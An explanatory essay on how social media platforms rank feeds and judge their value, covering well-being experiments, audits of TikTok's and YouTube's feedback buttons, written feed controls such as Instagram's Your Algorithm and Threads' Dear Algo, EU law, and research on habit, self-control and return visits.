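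Even a perfect classifier would lack context. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the same words can be a joke from a friend or a threat from a former partner, and that they may reach someone who is already having a terrible week.

Companies also report such figures in a way that hides some of the harm. Prevalence is the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content, so a prevalence of 0.05% means one view in 2,000. A person who watches 90 videos a day sees 630 a week, and if the rule-breaking videos are spread evenly, 27% of such users will see at least one in a week. This is partly why Meta's prevalence figures can look so much better than its survey results.

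### Why well-being hardly moves

A platform can usually change how people answer a narrow survey question by changing what they experience. If it lowers the ranking of posts that a nudity classifier detects, fewer people say they have seen nudity. Staff at the workshop reported that they had also reduced unwanted contact between teenagers and strangers. Ranking changes have much smaller effects on general well-being and on measures such as political polarisation, typically less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. On a life-satisfaction scale from 0 to 10, where answers usually have a standard deviation of about 2, that is less than a tenth of a point.

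In one experiment at Meta, hiding the number of likes on Instagram posts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but did not change general well-being. In another, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 to compare its "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in well-being.

Small average effects are what we should expect, because a change that matters a lot to a few people gets diluted. Imagine that a platform cuts the share of users who experience bullying each week from 10% to 8%, and that each person it spares gains half a standard deviation of well-being, which is a large improvement. Averaged over everyone, the gain is 2% of 0.5, or 0.01 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, an experiment needs roughly this many people in each group:

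people per group = 16 / d²

For the gain in well-being, that comes to 160,000 people in each group. Detecting the fall in bullying itself would take only about 3,300.

A null result in a large experiment rules out a big average effect from that change. If Facebook split its 100,000 people evenly, it could probably have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations. But the change could still have affected some people. A 1% average improvement may be a 10% improvement for a tenth of users and no improvement for the rest, and a feed with many diet videos could be harmless to most people and dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. These experiments also change what one group of users sees while their friends, and the people who make the posts, carry on largely as before, so they can't measure what would happen if everyone's feed changed and publishers adapted.

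One platform at the workshop suggested testing larger ranking changes and asking people about their last session when they next open the app. Their answers would depend less on their job, health and family than life satisfaction does.

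## Letting users correct the feed

User controls are always available, so people can object to a video as soon as it bothers them instead of waiting for the platform to survey them, but few do.

### How many people use the controls

Cunningham and colleagues report in their summary of a workshop that, on most of the platforms represented, only a few percent of users touch any ranking control apart from following accounts. A study of Twitter in 2022 found that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the ranked feed. Platforms can get more people to use these controls by introducing them to new users, prompting people during a session or showing a control on every post. One platform increased use as much as tenfold.

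Low use of a feed control doesn't mean that people are happy with the feed. Meta found in 2021 that only 0.72% of users hid like counts on posts when they had to turn that setting on themselves. When Meta turned it on for them, 35% left it on. The other 65% switched it off, so many people will change a setting if they dislike what it does. But about a third seem to have kept whatever Meta chose, so their inaction doesn't show which version they preferred.

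A platform can still learn a lot from the few people who press the buttons, just as it can from a few survey answers. In 2022, according to an internal analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Facebook users gave negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Facebook used light negative feedback, such as presses of the X in the corner of a post, to predict whether a user would dislike a post. When it added these predictions to its ranking, its survey measure of whether posts were "worth your time" rose by 3.3%. Measures of whether posts helped people understand political issues and whether they led to useful political discussions rose by 3.9% and 4.3%. Viral inflammatory content became 8–10% less common.

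Some people use feedback buttons for reasons other than correcting their feed. A 2019 study found that some Twitter users reported posts and accounts to benefit themselves or a cause. Some platforms therefore limit how much this feedback counts, and some have explored giving users trust scores.

Facebook's result shows that negative feedback can improve ranking on average, but it doesn't show that the people who gave the feedback got what they asked for. Someone who marks a betting video "Not interested" wants to see fewer betting videos. A platform could use that feedback to train its model, keep showing that person betting videos, and still see its average survey ratings rise.

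### An audit of TikTok's "Not interested" button

Some TikTok users complain that the app keeps showing them topics they have rejected. Kaplan and colleagues at Northeastern University tested this with automated accounts on the mobile app. Earlier audits had mostly used the website, although about two-thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices. In the app, users reach the "Not interested" button by holding a finger on the video or opening the "Share" menu, so some may not know it exists.

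To test what a button does, researchers need accounts that differ only in whether the button was pressed. Kaplan and colleagues made such accounts by cloning. They recorded the data that the app sent to TikTok about what one account watched and skipped, altered it to look as if it came from a new account, and sent it again. This gave the new account the same viewing history without it having watched anything. To check the method, they made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos and requested the next 200 videos for each. The clones received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than three accounts with no history.

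The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each topic. Each of the 15 runs had three phases of 200 videos:

1. **Building an interest.** An account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through its feed, watching every video on the topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds.
2. **Rejecting the topic.** The researchers made four clones of that account. Two skipped every video. The other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not interested".
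3. **Going back.** One account of each kind carried on as before. The other started watching videos on the topic again.

A language model classified each video as on or off topic using its description, hashtags and author's profile. Its labels matched those of human raters for 94–96% of a test set, but it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the figures for cooking are probably too low.

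TikTok adapted quickly to the accounts' interests. In the first phase, 44.5% of the videos shown to the cooking and betting accounts were on their topic, compared with 38% for the fitness account. Among the videos shown to accounts that skipped everything, 8.5% were about cooking and 1.5% were about each of the other topics.

A preliminary experiment on cooking gives the clearest measure of how well each kind of rejection works. Each row of the table covers 400 videos from two accounts.

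| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos as a share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% |

Skipping cut the share of cooking videos by about half. The button cut it by 84%, to a level not clearly different from that of an account with no interest in cooking. It did this even though the accounts first watched each video, which TikTok would normally treat as a sign of interest.

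The 15 runs gave less consistent results. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when an account that went back to watching the topic saw significantly more of it than the matching account that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | Runs in which the button reduced the topic more than skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
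| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button worked better than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs and about as well in the other five. Relapses occurred after skipping in 11 runs and after using the button in five.

Northeastern Global News, the university's own news service, reports in *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* that rejected topics may reappear within minutes after a user stops pressing the button. But the accounts where topics reappeared had also started watching those videos to the end again. No account stopped pressing the button and skipped the videos instead, so the experiment can't show whether a rejection wears off by itself.

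The number of relapses also depends on the statistical test. If the account that kept pressing the button saw 10 videos on the topic out of 200, the matching account would have had to see about 25 for the run to count as a relapse. The topic may therefore have partly returned in some runs that were not counted as relapses.

Whether a relapse is a fault depends on why the person went back. Someone who was bored with cooking videos in March but curious about them again in June would be glad the feed adapted. Someone trying to give up gambling who watches betting clips on one bad night would probably want the earlier rejection to count for more. Both leave the same record, a press of the button followed by viewing.

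Real users may also get weaker results than these accounts did, because few people would reject every video on a topic for 200 videos in a row. But real users may find new interests that replace the old one, which the automated accounts never did. Kaplan and colleagues add that the button can have a measurable effect and still disappoint people. If 4.75% of videos are still on the rejected topic, someone who watches 90 videos a day would see about four of them.

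### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

Mozilla found much weaker effects on YouTube in 2022. More than 20,000 volunteers used its browser extension, which added a button for rejecting a recommended video. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to groups, and the button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback for each group, or none. Mozilla then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones. Compared with sending no feedback, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" prevented 12% and "Not interested" prevented 11%.

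The 84% on TikTok and the 11% on YouTube aren't directly comparable, because the studies used the buttons differently and measured different things. The TikTok accounts rejected every cooking video they saw, while Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube as usual and pressed the button when they felt like it. Kaplan and colleagues counted all videos on a topic, while Mozilla counted videos similar to a particular one.

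Mozilla's comparison of the four kinds of feedback is more informative because Mozilla tested them all in the same way. YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" button leaves little doubt about what the user wants removed, but "Not interested" could mean that the user objected to the subject, the presenter or that one video.

### Training the feed on purpose

Many people try to correct a feed by changing what they watch. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), Li, Kuo and colleagues interviewed 34 active users of apps such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote. Interviewees often skipped a post quickly to see fewer like it, or clicked on one to see more. The researchers call this intentional implicit feedback. Users mean it as a message to the app, which records it as ordinary behaviour.

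People chose different methods for different purposes. They pressed buttons such as "Not interested" mainly to remove inappropriate posts and make recommendations more relevant. They deliberately clicked on or skipped posts both to make recommendations more relevant and to get more variety. The paper describes a student whose Douyin feed has become repetitive, and who skips videos she would normally enjoy so that the app will offer her something else.

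In the TikTok audit, deliberate skipping halved the share of cooking videos, which suggests that it can work. But a skip doesn't show why the user skipped. The student may like cat videos and only want a week without them.

Training a feed on people's behaviour also limits what they feel free to do. In *Bonsai*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 users of the social network Bluesky who had tried building their own feeds from written instructions. One was relieved to be able to like or reply to a post without worrying about how that would change their feed. Another said that lingering on a single post could fill an ordinary feed with similar ones. A third followed some academics to avoid seeming rude, whether or not they wanted to read the academics' posts.

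### Telling the feed in words

A written instruction can be more precise than a button. One of the Bluesky users enjoyed a person's academic posts but not their frequent posts about football. Blocking that person would remove both kinds of post, and muting words related to football worked only roughly. The user could write "Show me the research but not the football" to ask for exactly what they wanted.

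Until recently, platforms could not easily act on such sentences. Ranking systems represent each post as an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, with similar posts close together. Users can't interpret these numbers. In an explanation carried by the Civic Tech Field Guide, Instagram says that language models can now give a cluster of posts a name, such as "men's fashion". Users can then see which interests the system has inferred and correct them.

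Instagram gave all US Reels users a tool called Your Algorithm in December 2025. It lists a user's inferred interests, lets the user add or remove topics, and shows sample videos for each, according to RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users* (2025). Сизов's *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом* (2026) reports that Instagram extended the tool to its main feed and Explore page in June 2026.

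Threads, Meta's text-based network, lets users request changes to their feed through public posts. A user writes "Dear Algo" followed by what they want to see more or less of, and their feed changes for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Anyone who reposts the request gets the same change to their own feed. This suits someone who wants more basketball during a game or wants to avoid spoilers for a television show, but it is less suited to private requests, since few people would want to announce that they are trying to avoid diet videos.

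Threads does not act on every request. In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, says the main reasons are that the app may not allow or recommend that kind of content, or may not have enough of it yet. Posts that appear because of a request carry a label explaining why, so users can check whether Threads interpreted the request correctly.

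In October 2026 Facebook launched its own version of Your Algorithm, which covers the main feed and Reels. Users can describe their interests in their own words, and Facebook says recommendations respond immediately (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Facebook may also ask people who press "Interested" or "Not interested" what they liked or disliked, which could show whether someone objected to the subject or only to that post.

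People may also influence their feeds in words without meaning to. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use conversations with its AI features to personalise posts, reels and adverts. Someone who asks Meta's chatbot about an illness hasn't asked to see videos about it.

Few people press the feedback buttons, and writing a sentence takes more effort. Participants at the 2024 workshop raised this problem when discussing whether AI assistants could give users more control. A follow-up question after someone presses a button may reach more people than an empty text box, because the person already has a complaint in mind.

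### When behaviour contradicts an instruction

Suppose someone asks for less celebrity gossip and then watches three gossip clips to the end. The platform can keep following the instruction or treat the viewing as evidence that the person has changed their mind.

Meta says that Facebook combines users' written instructions with existing signals, according to *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026). Trattner, who researches news recommender systems, points out that users then can't know when an instruction might lose its effect. One simple way to combine instructions with signals would be to subtract a fixed amount from the score of every gossip clip when a user asks for less gossip. In this example, which uses invented scores, that amount is 0.30.

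| | Gossip clip before the instruction | Gossip clip after it | Science clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of the request | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| After the user watches three gossip clips | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

On the first day, the instruction puts science ahead of gossip. A few days later gossip leads again, although the instruction is still in force. If the platform removed gossip altogether, the user's viewing could not undo the instruction, but the user would also miss any gossip story they would have wanted to see.

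A user's behaviour can prolong the effect of an instruction as well as weaken it. On Threads, a request lasts three days, but Hayes says that engaging with lots of the requested posts should teach the main algorithm to keep showing them. A temporary request for basketball could therefore change the feed for much longer, which would suit someone who had discovered a new interest but not someone who only wanted to follow one tournament.

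Trattner argues that users should be able to say how far a correction goes and how long it lasts. Seeing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests. He would let later behaviour adjust a "show less" request if the platform makes this clear. But he thinks a pause or exclusion should last for its stated time unless the user deliberately changes it, so reading one article about a disaster should not cancel a month's pause on disaster videos.

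Giving users' instructions more weight than their behaviour fits the idea of a reflective preference better than treating every signal alike, because people who pause a subject have usually thought about what they want to avoid. But sometimes their behaviour is more considered than the instruction. Someone may pause a subject while irritated, then return to it for weeks with good reason. A platform could handle both cases by asking whether the person wants to end the pause, instead of ending it for them.

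Instagram lets users reset their recommendations, but then starts personalising them again based on what they do next. A reset helps people who want a fresh start, but not those who want to remove one interest for good and keep the rest.

### Bonsai: a feed built from instructions

Bonsai, the research system that the 15 Bluesky users tried, avoids the conflict by not learning from the user's behaviour at all. It builds a feed in four steps:

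1. The user describes the feed they want. A language model turns the description into a list of sources and preferences, which the user can edit.
2. Bonsai collects recent posts from those sources.
3. A language model scores each post from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the preferences, and removes any post that scores 0.
4. Bonsai orders the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity, using a balance that the user chooses.

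Bonsai still uses some engagement data, because it calculates a post's popularity from likes, replies and reposts, counting a reply as two likes and a repost as three. These are other people's reactions, so they can't pull the feed towards the user's own impulses, but using them can favour posts that provoke a response.

The participants used Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. For 15 of these, they asked Bonsai to filter out or reduce some kind of content. One participant wanted to avoid outrage, repetition and extreme political opinions. Another wanted research posts from people who also posted about politics, and was pleased to get them without the politics.

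El Malki and colleagues asked seven people to compare posts from 14 randomly chosen feeds with the users' written preferences. The raters judged 70% of the posts relevant, 16% not relevant and 7% to be posts that Bonsai should have excluded. These ratings measure how well Bonsai followed the written preferences, but not whether those preferences described what the users wanted, because the raters had no other information about what the users wanted.

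Some participants struggled to put their wishes into words. One could not describe their sense of humour. Another kept seeing posts that promoted tools without quite being adverts, and could not say what was wrong with them. A third wanted to see less about a political conflict that was harming their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that down when other people had to live through it. Several wanted to give examples of posts they liked instead of describing them.

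The work also discouraged some participants. Four made a serious effort to improve their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five were satisfied with the first version and changed little. The other six didn't get what they wanted from their first feed, and either gave up on it or built another. One of them had asked for posts by local people, which Bonsai couldn't find because it had no data on where users lived.

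The study had no comparison group, and its participants were all active on Bluesky and all but one were academics. If even they found the work tiring, most people probably would not do it, so a system like Bonsai seems more useful as an option for keen users than as the main feed of a large app.

### Compass: asking people while they scroll

Compass, Barua and colleagues' browser extension for YouTube Shorts, is meant for people who would never return to a settings page. Users create preferences such as "See more: science facts" or "Avoid: video games", and Compass helps them revise these as they scroll. When it is unclear whether a video about human culture counts as a science fact, Compass prompts the user to decide. If someone watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, it suggests adding a preference to avoid games.

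When fewer than 6% of the videos in the feed over two days match a "See more" preference, Compass searches for matching videos in a background tab, then watches and likes them so that YouTube's own system will recommend more. This automates the training that people already do by hand. If YouTube responds too slowly, Compass inserts matching videos into the feed. It also removes videos that match an "Avoid" preference before the user reaches them, partly because Mozilla had found that negative feedback on YouTube has little effect.

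Fifteen people tried the system for ten days, in up to five 30-minute sessions. Eight had the full version. The other seven had a version that still let them set preferences and removed videos they wanted to avoid, but never prompted them. It adjusted the feed once when they created a preference, and after that only when they pressed a button on a separate page.

| Average per person | Compass | Comparison group | Statistically significant? |
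|---|---|---|---|
| Videos matching a "See more" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% | Yes |
| Watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% | Yes |
| Videos matching an "Avoid" preference | 6.5% | 19.0% | No |
| Revisions to preferences | 11.5 | 0.14 | Yes |

The difference in revisions is the easiest to interpret. The comparison group, which had no prompts, made one revision in total, and one member forgot that the system existed. Both groups had created about ten preferences each, so the comparison group had cared enough to set up their feeds but did not maintain them. About four-fifths of the Compass group's revisions happened in the feed itself.

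The result for wanted videos is much less precise. The groups were small and people varied a lot, so the data are consistent with a true difference of anywhere from about 10 to 48 percentage points. Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive. They also recruited people through personal connections and assigned them to the two groups alternately instead of at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

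The gap may also shrink with time. Compass feeds matched people's preferences well from the first session and stayed about the same, while the comparison feeds improved by about six points per session. If both trends had continued, the comparison feeds would have caught up after roughly three more sessions. A longer trial would be needed to find out, because five sessions are too few.

"Wanted" also has a narrow meaning here. An automatic classifier judged whether each video matched a preference that the person had written. It made a fair number of mistakes, but these are unlikely to explain the whole gap because it judged both groups in the same way. Participants did not rate the videos in these figures, so 49.3% is not a measure of how many videos they were glad to have seen.

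The trial shows that prompts during viewing can get a few willing people to keep their preferences up to date, and that software can then move a real feed towards those preferences. It doesn't show whether Compass is better than ordinary YouTube Shorts, because nobody in the study used an unmodified feed. It also doesn't show whether Compass would help people stop watching, because the researchers set the session lengths. Participants mostly wrote preferences about topics and rarely about pace or compulsive use.

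### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main factors that determine their recommendations and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering a feed, users must be able to switch between them directly. The largest platforms must also offer at least one option without profiling, which uses data about the individual user. Trattner explains that neither rule gives users a general right to a full reset. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further, recommending permanent resets and feedback with swift, direct and lasting effects. They are voluntary, but the Commission considers them when judging whether a platform meets its legal duty to protect minors. National courts can also enforce the Act. In October 2025, in preliminary proceedings brought by the digital rights group Bits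 of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop Facebook and Instagram from discarding a user's choice of a feed without profiling. Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers behind the TikTok audit, told Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't work as described is a deceptive design and violates the Act. The audit alone would not settle such a case, because TikTok's button did reduce the rejected topics and the relapses came after the accounts had started watching those topics again. In November 2026 the Commission was still preparing another law, the Digital Fairness Act, which may cover unfair personalisation.

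## Using return visits as a test of value

Few people answer surveys or press feedback buttons, but a platform can count everyone who comes back. A platform's strongest argument for judging its feed by return visits is that people who get nothing from the feed will eventually stop opening it. Jonathan Stray, a Berkeley researcher who helped write the workshop summary by Cunningham and colleagues, says in Tech Policy Press' *ranking content on signals other than user engagement* that there is a pretty good argument that someone who returns to a product for months or years is getting something out of it.

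Return visits have an advantage over watch time because someone who opens the app the next day has slept since the last session and could do something else instead. In Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to return, so people should stop using a feed that wastes their time.

### Feeds without ranking

Several platforms have tested their ranking by giving random groups of users a feed close to reverse-chronological order. Cunningham and colleagues collected the public results.

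| Experiment | Change compared with the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Facebook, reported in 2018 | Time spent down 3% after 10 days, and still falling when the test ended |
| Facebook, 2020 | Time spent down 20% on average over three months |
| Instagram, 2020 | Time spent down 10% on average over three months |
| Twitter, holdout begun in 2016 | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |

These figures measure time spent and posts seen, not return visits. But several platforms told the workshop that retention also fell in their own long-term experiments, and that the losses lasted months or years. Losses that long can't be explained just by people taking a few weeks to get used to a different order.

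The experiments don't show that predicting engagement kept people coming back. The ranked feeds also used measures of quality, and the nearly chronological ones kept some filters and rules for variety. In the 2020 experiments, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram when users lost the ranked feed. Some of these users may have used the apps less because they saw more bad posts.

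Like the well-being experiments, these tests gave publishers little reason to adapt. If everyone had a chronological feed, publishers would have more reason to post constantly, since the newest post would come first. Users might then like the feed even less than the experiments suggest.

### When the first month was misleading

Facebook also kept a random group of users on a feed with fewer quality terms in its ranking score. The change mainly affected the ranking of clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show adverts. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. A team that judged the change after a month would have concluded that the quality terms made people use Facebook less.

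When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time also fell at first, but the fall reversed within three months. In both cases, people seem to have responded to low-quality material at first and then used the app less because of it.

Facebook's two-year result has another possible explanation. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) warns that a holdout group's experience gets worse if engineers neglect the models behind its feed. If Facebook updated those models less often, users in the holdout may have become less active for that reason. This is less likely to explain YouTube's three-month result, because the models had less time to go out of date.

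Both cases support judging a feed over a longer period, but they only compare early activity with later activity, so neither shows whether users approved of the time they spent. Waiting two years is also impractical for a team that has to choose between two ranking formulas this month. Researchers at Meta have tried to get the information sooner by studying when people return and by asking them whether they will.

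### Inferring value from the timing of visits

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that people can also return on impulse. Someone may close an app and pick up the phone again ten minutes later without thinking. The paper calls such impulsive decisions "System 1" and decisions that serve a person's long-term goals "System 2". It assumes that a useful session has a lasting influence on whether someone returns, while the influence of a tempting one fades quickly.

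Their model is a Hawkes process, a kind of model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Seismologists use such models for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Here the events are visits to the app:

visit rate now = base rate + sum, over past visits, of (a₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂t))

For each past visit, t is the time since that visit. On average, the visit triggers a₁ further visits because it was tempting and a₂ because it was useful. Both numbers depend on which videos the visit contained and on what tempts or benefits this user. The effect of temptation fades at a rate set by b₁, which is faster than the rate b₂ sets for the effect of usefulness.

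Suppose a tempting session has a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and a useful session has a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.4. With time measured in days and the fading rates Agarwal and colleagues used in their simulations (b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 1), each session raises the visit rate as follows.

| Time since the session | Tempting session, extra visits per day | Useful session, extra visits per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
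| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The tempting session and the useful session each trigger half a visit on average, so counting return visits would rate them equally. The timing of those visits distinguishes them, because the tempting session has more effect for about the first 11 hours and the useful one has more after that. Once the platform has estimated what benefits a user, it can rank videos by that alone.

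Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data would reveal both sets of preferences. The two effects must fade at different speeds, and the user must have seen a wide enough range of videos. The platform must already have a good numerical description of each video, and the content of a session must not depend on when the user visited before. Real feeds break this last condition because they change in response to earlier visits.

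The researchers tested the method only on simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. Ranking by estimated benefit gave these users the highest value possible in the simulation. Ranking by benefit and temptation together, which represented ranking by engagement, gave them little more than half as much value, even when the two conflicted only slightly. When the effects of benefit and temptation faded at the same speed, the method could not separate them.

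The method also needed a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, all for a single user. A person who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to make that many visits. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a platform could combine data from people who behave alike.

The method's main assumption is that whatever keeps drawing people back for a long time must be useful to them, and more data would not remove the need for it. People can also keep returning out of habit. The researchers say they do not model long-term addiction, and they warn against simply maximising daily active users, because a platform could do that by making every session tempting enough to trigger the next. They still expect the method to be roughly right on average, because earlier studies found a positive correlation between usefulness and long-term retention.

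### Meta asks people whether they will return

Bakhshi and colleagues used a survey that asked people, after a video, how likely they were to return to the app "to view more posts like this". The five possible answers ranged from "Very likely" to "Very unlikely". The researchers call this measure Retentive Relevance. They compared it with two questions that Meta already used, each in its own survey.

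| Question | Answers | Correlation with the question about returning |
|---|---|---|
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 63,708 | – |
| Was this video worth your time? | 76,263 | 0.63 |
| How well does this video match your interests? | 58,872 | 0.58 |

The three questions therefore overlap but are not interchangeable. Answers about returning were also only weakly related to likes, watch time and other behaviour, so the platform could learn something new from them.

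Bakhshi and colleagues next tried to predict whether each person would come back the following day. They counted people as returning only if those people watched more than a minimal number of videos. The basic model used the person's activity over the past 28 days and on the same day, their reaction to the video, its topic, and facts such as their age group. The researchers then added the answer to one survey question at a time. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

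| Information used | All users | Users with little recorded activity |
|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Matches interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Adding the answer about returning removed more than a fifth of the errors for all users. This is a surprisingly large effect for a question about one video, since a typical TikTok user in the donated histories watched about 90 a day. The answers may partly reflect how people already planned to use the app rather than their opinion of the video. Someone who opens the app every morning could truthfully answer "Likely" after a dull video.

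To use the question in ranking, Meta trained a simple model to predict whether a person would give one of the two positive answers or one of the two negative ones. It left neutral answers out of the training data because they made the model worse. Videos with a predicted chance of a positive answer above 76% moved up in the feed, those below 38% moved down, and the rest kept their scores. Meta tested this ranking for 14 days.

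| Measure | Change | Margin of error in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | Up 0.030% | 0.026 |
| How often people skipped videos | Down 0.188% | 0.085 |
| How often people liked videos | Up 0.169% | 0.100 |
| Communication activity | Up 0.052% | 0.039 |
| Presses of "Not interested" | Down 2.6% | 1.3 |
| Other negative feedback | Down 1.527% | 0.095 |
| Content that users reported | Down 1.36% | 0.11 |

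Bakhshi and colleagues describe these changes as percentage points in one place and percentages in another. Percentages make more sense because sessions per user is a count. If the changes are percentages, the new ranking produced about three extra sessions for every 10,000, and the true number could be anywhere from less than one to nearly six.

Complaints fell by much more, which suggests that people saw fewer videos they disliked. The fall was partly by design, because the model used signs of negative feedback to make its predictions. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that predicting next-day return and running a 14-day test cannot show that users benefit in the longer run.

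The study also can't show that people approve of what they return to. Bakhshi and colleagues wrote the question to capture intention to return, and preferred it to the others because its answers predicted return. To test whether returning means endorsement, researchers would have to choose a measure of endorsement without considering how well it predicts return, and then check whether it does.

"Worth your time" comes closer to such a measure, but the predictions for all users were no better with it. If people came back because they had found the videos worthwhile, we might expect it to help a little. One answer about one video could easily be too weak to show this, especially when the model already included how much the person used the app. Still, the result does not support the idea that people return to what they value.

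Meta's question also asks people what they expect to do rather than what they want to do. Asked whether he will take the drug again, Frankfurt's unwilling addict would correctly answer "Very likely", even though he wants to stop.

### Coming back for longer than intended

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, measured how much of their social media use people would rather avoid. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The economists randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other.

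The first treatment tested whether the apps were habit-forming. For three weeks, participants earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 39%. Using the apps less also made people want them less, so they still used them 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

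This is a problem for inferring value from lasting effects. About a fifth of the reduction remained in the second three-week period after the payments ended, so habit can affect use for weeks. By contrast, the slow effect that Agarwal and colleagues treat as usefulness had mostly faded after two days in their simulations, if time is in days. A model that treats every lasting effect as usefulness would count habitual use as evidence that the feed is useful.

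The second treatment, the optional time limits that Brown describes, tested for self-control problems. Participants used the apps less and would on average give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. Someone who enjoyed all their time on the apps would have no reason to pay for a limit.

Allcott and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate the combined effect of habit and self-control problems. Using the apps less today weakens the urge to use them tomorrow, so the effect builds up over time. They estimated that without self-control problems, participants would eventually use the apps for an average of 48 minutes a day less, or 31% less. The estimated reduction was below 10 minutes for 22% of participants and above 100 minutes for 13%.

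A count of daily active users would miss nearly all of this, because a person who wants to spend half an hour on an app counts as one active user whether they spend half an hour or an hour and a half. Participants also predicted their behaviour well, with those in the control group underestimating their future use by only about 4%. People can therefore answer Meta's question by predicting that they will return, and still spend more time on the app than they want.

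Return visits can be evidence of value even when people overuse an app. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief based on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) stress that people can use something more than they would like and still benefit from it. They estimate the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year across American social media users. Estimates of what individual platforms are worth to their American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. If these figures are roughly accurate, most people who return may be right to do so, even though many stay too long. Their return would then be evidence that the app is worth having, but not that its feed is as good as it could be.

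Habit alone isn't evidence of harm, since people also form habits by learning to use something well. Paying people to cut their use raised their overall well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration. Time limits had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

The estimates have other limits. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short video was as widespread as it is now, and did not cover TikTok. Its surveys guided people through setting limits, so a button in a settings menu would probably have less effect. The participants had chosen to join a study of phone use, although reweighting the sample to resemble American adults made the estimated self-control problem larger.

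The 2026 brief suggests a way to tell merely engaging features from addictive ones. Both increase use, but people choosing in advance would want to keep the engaging features and do without the addictive ones. A platform could ask users on a Sunday whether they want autoplay on for the coming week, and compare their choices with how autoplay changes their viewing.

### Coming back because everyone else is there

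Someone with perfect self-control may still return to an app they wish did not exist. If all of a student's friends make plans on Instagram, a student who leaves will miss those plans. Researchers usually measure an app's value by finding out how much a person would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else stays. That amount includes compensation for being left out, a problem the app creates.

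Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, designed experiments that account for an app's effect on people who don't use it. The participants were college students who used TikTok and Instagram, and careless answers could cost them real money. By the usual measure, both apps made the students better off. When the economists included the effect on non-users, the result turned negative. They call this a trap, in which active users of a platform would prefer it not to exist.

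Both results can be true of one person. Suppose a student would need to be paid $40 to give up TikTok for a month by herself, but would pay $10 for everyone at her college, including her, to give it up. TikTok looks valuable to her from the first figure, but the second shows that she would rather live without it if the others did too. While they still use it, she will open the app every day, and a platform that measures retention will count her as satisfied.

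The finding is narrower than the word "trap" might suggest. Students share a campus and a social life, so being left out may hurt them more than it hurts other people. Allcott and colleagues note that newer feeds depend less on friends and more on creators, which changes why users need other people on the platform. A student could also wish TikTok didn't exist because of its effect on her friends' attention, yet have no complaint about how it ranks the videos it shows her.

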